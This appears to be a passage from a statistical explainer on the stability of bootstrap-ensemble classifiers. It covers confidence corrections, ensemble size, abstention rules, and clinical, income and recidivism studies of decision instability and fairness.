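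The difference can be larger with more dimensions. In Efron and Tibshirani (1998), in *The Problem of Regions*, an estimate in four dimensions lies at a distance of 7 from the centre of a ball of radius 5. The share of resampled points outside the ball is 0.988, while the confidence level is 0.960, so the p-value is more than three times as large as the share suggests. To correct for curvature, they resample a second time around the point on the boundary closest to the estimate. If the boundary were flat, half of these new points would fall on the estimate's side. If the fraction is f instead, then

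confidence level ≈ Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − 2Φ⁻¹(f)).

In the example, f is 0.619 and the formula gives 0.951, which is much closer to 0.960 than the uncorrected 0.988. The correction can raise or lower the share. When Efron and colleagues applied a refined version to an evolutionary tree of malaria parasites, support for one group fell from 0.962 to 0.938 and support for another rose from 0.775 to 0.875. The refined version took about 20 times as much computation as the uncorrected share.

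A logistic regression with fixed predictors does not need this correction. It classifies a patient as high risk when a weighted sum of its coefficients exceeds a constant, so the boundary is flat. Selecting predictors or growing trees produces boundaries with corners and folds, so this justification for the simple reading does not apply.

With three or more classes, the usual definition of a confidence level can give absurd results. Efron and Tibshirani add a third region to their example, made up of all points more than 9.5 from the centre. This shrinks the region containing the estimate, so confidence in that region should fall, but the standard calculation raises it from 0.960 to 0.972. They suggest calculating the evidence for each alternative separately and subtracting the results from 1. They did this for a choice among five curves relating a drop in cholesterol to how faithfully patients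 took their medication. The share for the winning curve hardly changed, from 0.667 to 0.678, but the figure for one alternative tripled from 0.019 to 0.057, and the figure for another fell from 0.076 to 0.027. When there are several possible diagnoses, small vote shares are therefore a particularly unreliable guide to which of the less popular ones remain plausible.

### Confidence in what?

One can also treat v as the probability that θ is above the threshold. In the smooth case, it is exactly that probability if all values of θ were equally plausible before the hospital saw its data. Efron and colleagues use this argument to show that the share is at least a reasonable measure, although they are somewhat sceptical of its assumption.

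For a classifier that scores many patients, the assumption is about how common each level of risk is, and it often fails because high risks are rarer than low ones. Suppose the number of patients halves with every increase of one standard error in θ. An estimate just above the threshold is then more likely to be an overestimate for one of the many patients below it than an underestimate for one of the few far above it. Adjusting for this subtracts log 2, or 0.69, from Φ⁻¹(v), so a vote share of 0.95 for "high risk" becomes a probability of 0.83, and the example patient's 0.79 becomes 0.55. For patients estimated to be just below the threshold, the same adjustment makes the probability of "low risk" higher than its vote share.

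All these probabilities concern θ, the learning procedure's average estimate, not the patient's true risk. Felsenstein gave the same warning about his intervals, which he said contain the tree one would estimate from repeated sampling of many characters rather than the true tree. Strong support can be misleading if the tree-building method is inconsistent, meaning that it approaches a wrong tree as the data accumulate. Similarly, if a learning procedure systematically overestimates a patient's risk, every resampled model may share the error.

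Riley and Collins define the stability interval as the middle 95% of the resampled estimates. They don't claim that it contains the patient's true risk, since in their view no fitted model is true. The interval is also less likely to contain a new model's estimate than the word "stability" suggests. In the smooth case, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the original estimate, but the difference between that estimate and one from a fresh sample has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. A new model's estimate for the same patient would therefore fall inside the interval only about 83% of the time.

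## How many resampled models are enough?

If the hospital drew another 101 bootstrap samples from the same 500 records, the patient who got 80 votes for "high risk" might get 76 or 85. This variation, called simulation noise, comes from the random draws in step 2 and shrinks as B grows. How large B has to be depends on what the hospital wants to learn. Measuring one patient's vote share accurately takes hundreds of models or more. Finding out which class has the majority usually takes about ten, but for a few patients it takes thousands. The error rate of the majority vote depends mainly on how many patients have nearly even votes.

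### Measuring the vote share

For a fixed training set, the resampled models are independent, and each votes for the class with probability v. The number of votes is therefore binomial, and the standard error of v_B is √(v(1 − v)/B).

| Vote share v | B = 25 | B = 100 | B = 200 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| 0.90 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
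| 0.95 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Halving the error takes four times as many models. For out-of-bag shares, it takes about 270 models to get 100 votes per training case.

The usual 95% interval, v_B plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails near 0 and 1. For 98 votes out of 100 it runs from 0.953 to 1.007, and for 100 out of 100 it has no width at all. Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. Its limits are

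(v_B + z²/2B ± z·√(v_B(1 − v_B)/B + z²/4B²)) / (1 + z²/B),

with z = 1.96. It gives 0.930 to 0.994 for 98 votes and 0.963 to 1 for a unanimous 100. For the example patient's 80 votes out of 101, it gives 0.70 to 0.86.

A unanimous vote can make a decision look more stable than it is. If a fraction d of all possible resampled models would dissent, the chance that none of B models dissents is (1 − d)^B. For B = 100 and d = 0.03, this chance is about 5%, so a unanimous vote of 100 models is compatible with a dissent rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the highest dissent rate compatible with a unanimous vote is 3/B, which is 1.5% for 200 models and 0.3% for 1,000. In the smooth case, a dissent rate of 3% (v = 0.97) means that a model trained on fresh data would reverse the decision about 9% of the time.

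Simulation noise matters most when a rule turns the score into a verdict. With 101 models, for example, a self-consistency cut-off of 0.75 requires at least 87 votes for the larger class. An input with v = 0.80 should fail but passes in 7% of runs, and an input with v = 0.90 should pass but fails in 8%. At v = 0.85, just under the cut-off, the input passes 44% of the time, so two analysts who each ran the whole procedure on the same data would reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

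With 1,001 models, the inputs at 0.80 and 0.90 land on the wrong side of the cut-off less than once in 10,000 runs, but an input at 0.84 still passes in about one run in eight. More models narrow the band of doubtful inputs, but some input will always be so close to the cut-off that its verdict depends on which models happened to be drawn, so it makes sense to publish the vote counts along with the verdicts.

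### Finding the majority

Often the hospital only needs to know which class would get the most votes if it could train infinitely many resampled models. This takes far fewer models when v, the share of those votes that would go to a given class, is far from one half. To match that result 99% of the time, a majority vote needs 5 models if v is 0.90, 13 if it is 0.80, and about 130 at 0.60, 540 at 0.55 and 13,500 at 0.51.

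Hernández-Lobato, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2013) found in *How large should ensembles of classifiers be?* that the prediction settles after a few models' votes for most inputs, but a small fraction of inputs need very many. For large T, the fraction that need more than T models is proportional to T^(−1/2).

If an input's v differs from one half by u, the number of models needed to settle it is proportional to 1/u². The inputs that need more than T models are therefore those whose v is within some multiple of 1/√T of one half. If the inputs are spread fairly evenly over that narrow band, the unsettled fraction is proportional to the band's width, so going from 100 models to 10,000 reduces it only by a factor of ten.

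The same reasoning gives the fraction of inputs on which the majority of B models differs from the majority of infinitely many. This is approximately

f(½) / √(2πB),

where f is the density of v across inputs and f(½) is its height at an even split. If v is spread evenly from 0 to 1, f(½) is 1, and 101 models give the wrong majority for about 4% of inputs. If even splits are a tenth as common, the figure is 0.4%. Lopes describes the 2013 derivation of the square-root rate as informal. The rate depends on the density being smooth near one half, and it would fail if many inputs had exactly even votes.

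Solving for B gives f(½)²/(2π(1 − α)²), where α is the required average confidence. At 99%, this is about 1,600 models if f(½) is 1 but only 16 if it is 0.1. *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (2026) describes the same scaling with the square of the density of hard examples, and its estimates at the 99% level range from tens to thousands of trees. It also describes a method that measures agreement among ten forests with different random seeds and fits a curve relating agreement to the number of trees. The method then picks the point on the curve where ten more trees would improve agreement by no more than one millionth. For one dataset and one measure of stability, it recommended 708,000 trees. A fixed default size can therefore be larger than necessary for one dataset and much too small for another.

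### Stopping when the vote is clear

For most inputs, the majority class becomes clear before all the models have voted, so one can count the votes one at a time and stop when the outcome is no longer in serious doubt. *An urn model for majority voting in classification ensembles* (Soto, Suárez and Martínez-Muñoz, 2016) treats the trained models as marbles in an urn, coloured by the class each one predicts. Counting a model's vote corresponds to drawing a marble without replacement. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possible content of the urn from the colours drawn so far, and hence the probability that the current leader will win the full count.

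Suppose 101 models, polled in random order, vote between two classes, and every possible split of the votes was equally likely beforehand. If the first five votes are all for "high risk", the probability that the majority of the full ensemble agrees is 0.987. A sixth such vote raises it to 0.994, so a rule that requires 99% would stop there. If one of the early votes goes the other way, the count has to reach 8 to 1 to meet that threshold. Certainty would take 51 votes for the same class.

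The starting assumption matters because real votes are rarely spread evenly. Soto and colleagues replaced it with the distribution of out-of-bag votes on the training data and compared the two versions on 21 classification problems, using forests of 101 trees and a 99% requirement. The number of trees consulted fell from 6 to 1 on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, where nearly all trees agree, and from 8.8 to 4.1 on congressional voting records. It hardly changed on sonar signals (32.1 and 32.6), where the votes are spread widely.

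With the even prior, the rule consulted more trees than necessary on the easier problems. For the voting records, the rule allowed the early decision to differ from the full ensemble's in 1% of cases, but it differed in only 0.1% with the even prior, compared with the full 1% with the fitted prior. The researchers also tried consulting the same number of trees for every input, equal to the fitted version's average. This produced more disagreement than the target allowed, because it used more votes than needed on clear cases and too few on close ones.

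The urn model predicts the decision of a particular set of 101 models that the developers have already trained, so it reduces the computation needed to use the models but not to train them. A hospital that wants to train fewer models needs a rule for the infinite ensemble instead. *Inference on the prediction of ensembles of infinite size* (2011), by the same researchers who studied the square-root law, provides one. With an even prior, the infinite ensemble needs a count of 9 to 1, slightly more than the 8 to 1 that is enough for an urn of 101.

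Early stopping is a poor way to measure agreement. Six identical votes are enough to identify the majority decision at the 99% level under the even prior, but they are compatible with a v as low as 0.61. The share at stopping also tends to be too high, because the rule stops when the count happens to be lopsided. If the hospital wants a score as well as a decision, it should fix B in advance.

### Declining to answer

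One can also fix the number of models and abstain when the vote is too close. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, do this with a hypothesis test. They take the two classes with the most votes and calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven if each of those votes were a fair coin toss. The ensemble returns the leading class if this two-sided p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. They prove that, for any input, the probability of returning a class other than the true majority is at most α.

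With α = 0.05, five models can never return an answer, because even a 5–0 vote has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. Ten models need a vote of at least 9–1, 15 need 12–3, 20 need 15–5 and 101 need 61–40. With about 1,000 models, a majority of 53% is enough. The test checks only whether the ensemble has identified the majority, so it accepts smaller majorities as B grows. An input with v = 0.60 will nearly always get an answer from 1,000 models, even though two of them chosen at random would disagree about it 48% of the time. A self-consistency cut-off of 0.75 requires a majority of about 85% however many models there are.

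Black and colleagues tested their method on seven datasets, using neural networks that differed in the random seed or in one omitted training example, which is a milder change than a bootstrap sample. For 57% of the test cases in a German credit dataset, at least two of 24 single networks with different seeds disagreed. Among 24 ensembles of ten networks each, no two gave conflicting answers on any test case, but the ensembles abstained on 29% of the cases. With 20 networks each, they abstained on 16.5%. On the Adult income dataset, the abstention rates were 4.3% with ten networks and 2.4% with 20.

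The absence of conflicts is less surprising than the 5% limit suggests, because a ten-model ensemble gives the wrong majority only if at least nine models vote for the less popular class. Even when v is almost exactly one half, the chance of that is 11/1,024, or about 1%, and it falls quickly as v moves further from one half.

The same test works for bootstrap models because they are independent once the training set is fixed. The guarantee covers only the class that infinitely many models resampled from this training set would choose, which may differ from the class that most models trained on fresh data would choose.

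### The error rate of the majority vote

If the hospital decides by majority vote, it may also want to know how far the error rate of 101 models could be from that of infinitely many. Most differences between the two ensembles' individual decisions cancel out in the error rate. Suppose that 4% of decisions differ. If half of these differences correct a mistake and half introduce one, the error rate stays the same. The error rate can therefore settle long before every patient's decision does, and a flat error curve doesn't prove that individual decisions are stable.

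Lopes derived an upper bound on the remaining variation for two classes in 2016, and presents it in *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles*. For t models and a large t, the variance of the error rate within one class, over repeated runs on the same training set, is at most approximately

f(½)² / (4t).

Here f is the density of v among the test cases whose true class is that one. For patients who died, f can be pictured as a histogram of their vote shares in the limit, scaled to a total area of 1, and f(½) is its height at one half. If 5% of these patients have a v between 0.45 and 0.55, then f(½) is about 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. The standard deviation of their error rate is then at most 0.5/(2√101), or 2.5 percentage points, with 101 models, and 0.8 points with 1,000.

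Only the height of f at one half matters, because adding models to a large ensemble can reverse only the nearly even votes. The bound describes the worst case, in which all those votes change in the same direction. In an ensemble Lopes constructs to show this case, each model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses class 1 for every input whose v is at least that number. The threshold for the majority vote is then the median of the t random numbers. That median has a variance of about 1/(4t), and moving the threshold by a small amount changes the error rate by f(½) times that amount, which gives the formula.

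Error rates vary less between real ensembles than the bound allows. Lopes trained 5,000 random forests of 500 trees on each of six datasets and measured how much their error rates differed. For one class of the abalone data, the standard deviation was 0.37 percentage points, while the bound estimated from held-out cases was 1.94. Across the six datasets, the estimated bound was about 1.3 to 6.5 times the actual standard deviation. Estimating the bound takes very little computation because it needs only the vote shares of held-out or out-of-bag cases.

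Lopes's 2019 method estimates the standard deviation of an ensemble's error rate without training new models. It draws t models with replacement from the t already trained, computes the error rate of their majority vote, and repeats this many times. Because the standard deviation falls as 1/√t, developers can use a small first ensemble to estimate how large the final one should be. Suppose 100 models give a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points and the developers want three standard deviations to fit within 0.3 points. The standard deviation has to fall by a factor of four, which takes 16 times as many models, or 1,600. Lopes warns against judging convergence by the average error rate over many runs, because that average approaches its limit at the faster rate of 1/t, while the error rate of the developer's single ensemble still fluctuates.

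Adding more models does not always make the majority vote more accurate. If only 45% of models classify a patient correctly, a single model has a 45% chance of being right, but the majority vote of a large number of models is almost certain to be wrong. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) shows that any number of voters can give the lowest error rate, depending on how the errors are distributed.

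When each model is expensive, one would like to predict the benefit of a large ensemble before training it. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, do so from three models. With two classes, their estimate of the error rate for N models is

(4/3) × (L − (N − 1)c / (2N)),

where L is the average error rate of a single model and c is the average churn. Suppose three models have an average error rate of 0.20 and a churn of 0.16. The formula predicts an error rate of 0.171 for 10 models, 0.161 for 101 and 0.160 in the limit, so there would be little reason to train more than ten or twenty. Problems with more classes need an extra term, because two models can then both be wrong and still disagree.

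The formula works because L − c/2 equals the average, over inputs, of the squared fraction of models that are wrong. Kim and colleagues define an ensemble's polarization as the fraction of inputs that most models get wrong, divided by this average, so multiplying the polarization by the average gives the majority vote's error rate. The factor of 4/3 is the weak point, because polarization can lie anywhere between 0 and 4, and the researchers only conjecture that it stays below 4/3 for neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. Their predictions came close to the true error rates for image classifiers on five test sets. Logistic regressions on bootstrap samples are quite different, so measuring their polarization would be safer than assuming it. The formula is also too pessimistic for very small ensembles. For N = 1, it gives 4/3 of the single model's error rate.

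### Choosing a size

Published ensemble sizes vary widely, partly because researchers use the models for different purposes. Riley and Collins suggest at least 200 models and mention 1,000 as an example. They need this many because they report percentiles of the estimated risk as well as votes. With 200 models, only five estimates lie below the 2.5th percentile, and the value reported as the 2.5th percentile could be anything from about the 0.8th to the 5th. With 1,000 models, the range is about the 1.6th to the 3.6th. Cooper and colleagues use 101 models in their fairness research, which is enough to tell a vote share of 0.75 from one of 0.95, and an odd number rules out ties between two classes. The ensembles of ten in Black and colleagues' experiments can identify clear majorities but measure one person's vote share very coarsely, since a unanimous vote of ten is compatible with a v of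 0.74.

An average over a test set needs fewer models than a score for a single input. Kim and colleagues show that estimating average churn from N models gives an error of about 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation, across models, of a model's average disagreement with the others. If σ is 0.01, ten models estimate average churn to within about 0.006, but ten votes are far too few to score any one input reliably.

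Beyond a few hundred models, adding more mostly makes the result reproducible. It removes the simulation noise in v_B, but not the scatter of v around π that comes from having only one training set. In the smooth case, the training set contributes a standard deviation of 1 to Φ⁻¹(v). At v = 0.80, simulation adds a standard deviation of 0.45 with 10 models and 0.14 with 101. These errors are independent, so their variances add, and the total standard deviation is 1.10 with 10 models, 1.01 with 101 and 1.00 with infinitely many. Simulation noise matters more when agreement is high. At v = 0.99, the total with 101 models is about 1.07. For the example patient, a million models would determine v to three decimal places, but the range for π would be almost as wide as the 0.20 to 0.99 that the hospital gets from 101.

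## How unstable are real decisions, and are the unstable ones more often wrong?

Retraining changes hardly anyone's class when a simple model is trained on tens of thousands of patients, but it changes many people's when there are only a few hundred. Some decision trees remain unstable even with much more data. The decisions that change are wrong more often, partly because of arithmetic. But a learning procedure can give almost perfectly stable decisions and still be wrong about one person in five.

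### Models of death after a heart attack

Riley and Collins used the records of 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. They fitted models to all the records and to random subsets. The table gives the average absolute difference between a patient's resampled and original estimates. The LASSO is a regression with a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero.

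| Patients (deaths) | Learning procedure | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40,830 (2,851) | Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 0.0027 |
| 300 (21) | Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 0.030 |
| 752 (53) | Logistic regression, 27 predictors | 0.038 |
| 752 (53) | LASSO, 27 predictors | 0.029 |
| 752 (53) | LASSO, 7 predictors | 0.019 |
| 752 (53) | Random forest, default settings | 0.047 |
| 752 (53) | Random forest, trees at most 3 levels deep | 0.019 |
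| 752 (53) | The same, with 300 patients set aside to correct the estimates | 0.045 |

The average difference is 11 times larger with 300 patients than with 40,830. This is close to the factor of 11.7 expected if the difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Most of the risks are small, so an average difference of 0.03 can be large relative to them. Riley and Collins therefore also plot every resampled estimate against the original one. With all the records, the points form a narrow band around the diagonal, and no patient's average difference exceeds about 0.02. With 300 patients, the largest average difference is 0.17, and the resampled estimates for someone with an original estimate of 0.5 range from 0.1 to 0.8.

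The models with 27 predictors contain the seven real ones and 20 columns of random numbers. When all 27 are forced in, patients with an original estimate of 0.3 have a 95% range of about 0.05 to 0.7. The LASSO narrows this only to about 0.1 to 0.6, because it keeps different noise columns in different resamples and sometimes drops real predictors. It is more stable without the noise columns, but an estimate of 0.4 still ranges from about 0.2 to 0.6 with 752 patients, the minimum for seven predictors by the researchers' own formula.

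The random forest's settings affect its stability more than the choice of algorithm does. With the software's defaults, which let the trees grow to any depth, a patient with an estimate of 0.1 could get anything from 0 to 0.5. Limiting the depth to three levels made the forest as stable as the LASSO. Choosing the settings automatically from the data made it less stable than either the defaults or the depth limit did.

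Some of the default forest's instability probably comes from scoring patients in the training set, because a deep tree's estimate for a patient depends heavily on that patient's own record, which many bootstrap samples leave out. Only 53 of the 752 patients died, so most estimates above 0.6 are probably for patients whose deaths are in the training data, and those estimates drop when a sample omits the patient's record. A new patient's estimate can't change for this reason.

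### From estimates to decisions

A shift in the estimate changes a patient's class only if it crosses the threshold. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured how often this happens in the same heart-attack data. They fitted a LASSO model with eight predictors to all 40,830 patients and again to a random 500, of whom 35 died, and set the threshold at 0.10. With the full data, the classification instability index was small except for patients whose estimate was very close to the threshold. With 500 patients, some people with an estimate of 0.20 had an index of 15% to 20%. If the smooth case roughly applies, a model trained on a fresh 500 patients would reverse the decision for these people 23% to 28% of the time.

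The c-statistic, the usual measure of accuracy, did not reveal this. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. It was 0.80 for the model trained on all the patients and 0.82 for the model trained on 500, and 95% of the resampled models from the small data set scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Riley and colleagues explain that the c-statistic summarises the whole group, so it can stay nearly the same while individual estimates change a lot.

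The smallest of the clinical studies also has the least stable decisions. In *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly*, Ruiz, Mateu-Estivill and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from scans which patients would respond to a common drug treatment for acromegaly, an excess of growth hormone usually caused by a tumour of the pituitary gland. They had suitable data on 49 patients, 26 of whom responded. Their automated procedure computes many texture measurements from each scan, keeps three and fits a logistic regression. In cross-validation it classified 33 of the 49 patients correctly (67%).

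Ruiz and colleagues repeated the selection of measurements and the model fitting on 1,000 bootstrap samples. On average, 26.3% of the resampled models disagreed with the original model about a patient, where random guessing would give 50%. For 6 of the 49 patients, most resampled models disagreed with the original. That cannot happen in the smooth case, and the likely cause is that the selected measurements varied from sample to sample. The measurement chosen most often appeared in only 50.5% of the resampled models, and the next two appeared in 27.0% and 15.5%.

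In cross-validation, the same leading measurement appeared in 98% of the models. Those models kept more than three measurements, which explains some of the difference. Cross-validation also makes a selection look more stable than it is, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their patients.

The paper's headline accuracy of 79.6% comes from a different model, which uses three measurements the researchers picked by hand after the automated analysis. The stability figures apply only to the automated model, and even there they may be too favourable, because the researchers scored the same patients they had used to train the models and gave every resample the same number of responders.

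### Court and income records

Cooper and colleagues did the largest of these studies, using data sets commonly used to test the fairness of classifiers. COMPAS holds records of 6,167 people, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Old Adult holds census records of 30,162 people, and the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000. The researchers used 101 resampled models and a threshold of 0.5, and repeated the experiment on several random splits into training and test data.

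With random forests on COMPAS, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, the level of a coin toss. On Old Adult, most people were above 0.9, but men's predictions were less consistent than women's. Averaged over all levels of self-consistency, the shares of men and women below a given level differed by about 13 percentage points. On COMPAS, the same difference between white and non-white people was less than one point.

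The researchers then withheld the decision for everyone with a self-consistency below 0.75 (fewer than 87 of the 101 votes for the larger class). The table shows the results, including a newer census data set of 195,665 Californians with a similar income task. Each cell gives separate figures for non-white and white people in COMPAS, and for women and men in the other two data sets.

| Data and procedure | Withheld | Error of single models | Error among cases decided |
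|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 23% / 22% | 33% / 33% | 28% / 29% |
| COMPAS, decision trees | 62% / 64% | 39% / 38% | 24% / 22% |
| COMPAS, random forests | 54% / 54% | 37% / 36% | 23% / 24% |
| Old Adult, logistic regression | 2% / 4% | 8% / 19% | 7% / 18% |
| Old Adult, decision trees | 18% / 38% | 11% / 23% | 3% / 9% |
| Old Adult, random forests | 11% / 28% | 9% / 21% | 4% / 11% |
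| California income, logistic regression | 1% / 1% | 22% / 22% | 21% / 22% |
| California income, decision trees | 49% / 51% | 24% / 26% | 7% / 8% |

For random forests on Old Adult, the error rate was about 40% on the withheld cases and 8% on the decided cases, compared with 17% for single models on all cases. The error rates for men and women imply that the rule withheld a little over a fifth of all cases, and that these contained more than half of the mistakes.

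The California rows show that stability depends heavily on the learning procedure. For the same people and the same task, the rule withheld half of the trees' decisions and 1% of the logistic regressions' decisions. The logistic regressions were almost perfectly stable but wrong about 22% of the time.

### Why disagreement goes with error

Let p be the probability that the outcome is class 1, and let π be the population share for that class. A randomly chosen model is then wrong with probability

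π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p = ½ − ½(2π − 1)(2p − 1).

If π is one half, the last term is zero, and the error rate for single models is one half whatever p is. If π is 0.85, the error rate can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on p, so single models can have a high error rate even when the vote is lopsided.

Once the outcome is known, the fraction of models that got a case wrong is the share of votes for the other class. Under the 0.75 rule, at least 15 of the 101 models are wrong about every withheld case, so part of the gap in error between withheld and retained cases results from the rule itself. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that withheld cases have more error from variation between models, so their total error must be higher if the other sources of error are the same on average in both groups.

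The majority vote need not be wrong often, even when the models disagree. Suppose a patient has an unusual condition that is fatal in 90% of cases, but the training set has so few examples of it that only 60% of models predict death. A single model is wrong with probability 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90, or 0.42. If the majority vote predicts death, it is wrong with probability 0.10.

Whether a close vote means a hard case depends on why the models disagree. With a threshold of 0.5 and a procedure that is right on average, outcomes for inputs near the boundary are close to a coin toss, and no classifier can predict them well. With the hospital's threshold of 0.20, the outcome at the boundary is fairly predictable, since four patients in five survive, but the two decisions have equal expected costs. Calling such a patient low risk has an expected cost of 0.20 × 4 = 0.8, and calling the patient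 high risk has an expected cost of 0.80 × 1 = 0.8. The hospital therefore loses little, on average, by deciding such cases arbitrarily, though the patients may still object.

High agreement does not predict accuracy when the outcome itself is uncertain. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (Butler, Spirtos and colleagues, 2026) fitted a LASSO model to 6,021 children, using only what was known around birth. The model was very stable, with an average difference of 0.008 between resampled and original risk estimates, although this is partly because no child's estimated risk exceeded 0.26. The classification instability index was close to zero for most children, except those near the 8% risk threshold. Yet the c-statistic was only 0.66, and of the 750 children the model labelled high risk, 656 did not have poor mental health at age seven. Most of the 750 may still have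 had a true risk above 8%, since 12.5% of them did have poor mental health, but retraining the model cannot show which children those will be.

If the trees trained on the California data were deep, their vote share estimated how often similar people earn at least $50,000. Near-unanimous votes would then occur mostly for people whose incomes are easy to predict, which would explain why agreement identified the accurate decisions so well. Logistic regressions vote almost unanimously on both easy and hard cases, although their estimates still distinguish a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.95.

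This makes the table a poor guide to whether retraining is worthwhile. A fair comparison would also withhold a single logistic regression's decisions for the half of the Californians with estimates closest to 0.5, then compare its errors on the rest with those of the trees. If the regression did as well, the 101 resampled models would have added nothing to what one model's confidence provides.

In the smooth case, a single model ranks inputs by d, the distance between its estimate and the threshold, while agreement ranks them by d/s, where s is the standard error of the estimate. The rankings can differ only if s varies, and it is larger for people unlike most of those in the training set. Suppose two of the hospital's patients both have an estimated risk of 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.10. The vote shares for "high risk" are 0.99 and 0.69. The lower share shows, as the estimate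 alone does not, that the second patient's true risk could easily be below the threshold of 0.20. But if both estimates are right on average, the two patients are equally likely to die. Retraining therefore helps to find decisions on the wrong side of the threshold, while a model's own probabilities are the better guide to how often the predicted outcome won't occur.

### What withholding a decision costs

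Someone still has to decide the withheld cases. For random forests on Old Adult, if staff also got 40% of these cases wrong, the overall error rate would be about 15%, only slightly below the 17% for single models. The rule is worthwhile only if the people or procedures that decide these cases do better, and cases that are hard for 101 models may be hard for them too.

Withholding classifications can also remove one class almost entirely from those that remain. On a German data set of 690 loan applicants, the rule withheld 65% of the decision trees' classifications. Among the applicants it did classify, it rated 99.6% of the women and 97.7% of the men good credit risks, up from about 71% for single trees. The error rate fell from about 32% to 10%, and nearly all the remaining errors were bad risks classified as good. A bank using this rule would get a list of its safest applicants but hardly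 any rejections, so the low error rate is a poor measure of how well the trees identify bad risks.

The rule can withhold decisions from some groups more often than others. With random forests on Old Adult, it withheld decisions from 28% of men and 11% of women. Cooper and colleagues think this may be acceptable, since the alternative is to give one group more arbitrary and less accurate decisions, and they found such differences uncommon in their other data sets. Whether it is acceptable depends on how the withheld cases are handled, because a careful review by a person can help those affected, while a delay of months can harm them.

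To withhold fewer decisions, the researchers also tried bagging before scoring, which they call super ensembling. Each of the 101 voters is then a majority vote among several models (51 for COMPAS and Old Adult) trained on resamples of that voter's own bootstrap sample. For random forests on COMPAS, the share of cases withheld fell from 54% to 11%, but the error among the cases decided rose from 23–24% to 30–32%. On Old Adult, that error rose from 8% to 14%. Bagging makes the voters agree on many hard cases, so these cases now get decisions, which are often wrong.

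The score also now measures how stable a bagged vote is, so a hospital that uses a single model can't cite it as evidence that the model's decisions are stable. The nesting is necessary because 101 bags drawn from the same full training set would differ only by simulation noise and would agree on nearly everything, however much the decisions depended on the data.

For logistic regression on COMPAS, bagging before measuring agreement cut the share withheld from about 23% to 4%. This is hard to explain, because in the smooth case a bagged model makes the same decision as a single one, so bagging should barely affect agreement. The data set has 404 features and fewer than 5,000 training cases, so these regressions may be far from the smooth case.

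### Does unfairness disappear?

Cooper and colleagues report that error rates were close to equal between groups in almost all the tasks once they accounted for arbitrary decisions, even without any method designed to improve fairness. They question earlier research that found large gaps. On COMPAS, they report that false-positive rates for white and non-white people differed by only 1.8 to 3 percentage points.

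The paper's tables do not support a claim that strong. The paper defines the false-positive rate in the usual way, as the fraction of truly negative people who are classed as positive. But in the tables, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to the total error rate, which is possible only if both are fractions of the whole group.

The usual rates follow from the other columns. Single logistic regressions predicted that 45.3% of non-white people would reoffend. False positives made up 14.7% of the group, so the other 30.6% were correctly predicted to reoffend. Another 18.3% reoffended although the models predicted they would not, so 48.9% reoffended in total and 51.1% did not. The false-positive rate is therefore 14.7/51.1, or 29%. The table repeats the calculation for both groups, with non-white people first.

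| COMPAS, logistic regression | Single models | Cases decided | Cases decided, bagging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, share of whole group | 14.7% / 12.6% | 11.4% / 8.4% | 12.9% / 11.1% |
| False positives, share of those who did not reoffend | 29% / 21% | 22% / 13% | 25% / 18% |
| False negatives, share of whole group | 18.3% / 20.7% | 16.5% / 20.5% | 18.0% / 20.8% |
| False negatives, share of those who reoffended | 37% / 53% | 34% / 55% | 37% / 54% |

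Under the usual definition, the gap in false positives is 7 to 9 points, and withholding decisions does not close it. The gap in false negatives grows from 16 points to 21 under the simple rule. On Old Adult, the definition changes which group is worse off. Random forests wrongly assigned 11.6% of all men and 5.3% of all women to the lower income class. Among people who earned at least $50,000, they made this error for about 37% of the men and 46% of the women.

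Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of individual models within each group varied widely, so much of a gap measured on a handful of models may be due to chance. They cite later work by Ko and colleagues, who also found that ensembles of neural networks were fairer. Averaging over many models makes any gap easier to measure, but it removes only the part that comes from variation between models.

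### Returning more than one class

When a decision is close, a classifier can return all the classes still in contention instead of withholding an answer. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2025) gives a rule for this with a mathematical guarantee. The ordinary rule, the argmax, picks the class with the highest score, so a tiny change in the scores can change the answer. The inflated argmax also returns any class that a small change would put clearly in front. Specifically, it returns class j if moving the list of scores by a distance of less than ε would give class j a lead of at least ε/√2. With two classes, it returns both when their scores differ by less than ε/√2.

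The scores have to come from bagging, which averages them over resampled models. Suppose one removes a single random example from the training set and repeats the whole procedure. Soloff and colleagues prove that the old and new answers have no class in common with probability at most

δ = (1/ε²) × (1 − 1/C)/(n − 1) × q/(1 − q),

where C is the number of classes and q is the probability that a given training example appears in a resample. For full-size bootstrap samples, q/(1 − q) is about 1.72. For samples of half the data drawn without replacement, it is 1. The guarantee holds for every data set, input and learning algorithm, as long as the bagging uses infinitely many resamples, and the researchers extend it to finite numbers.

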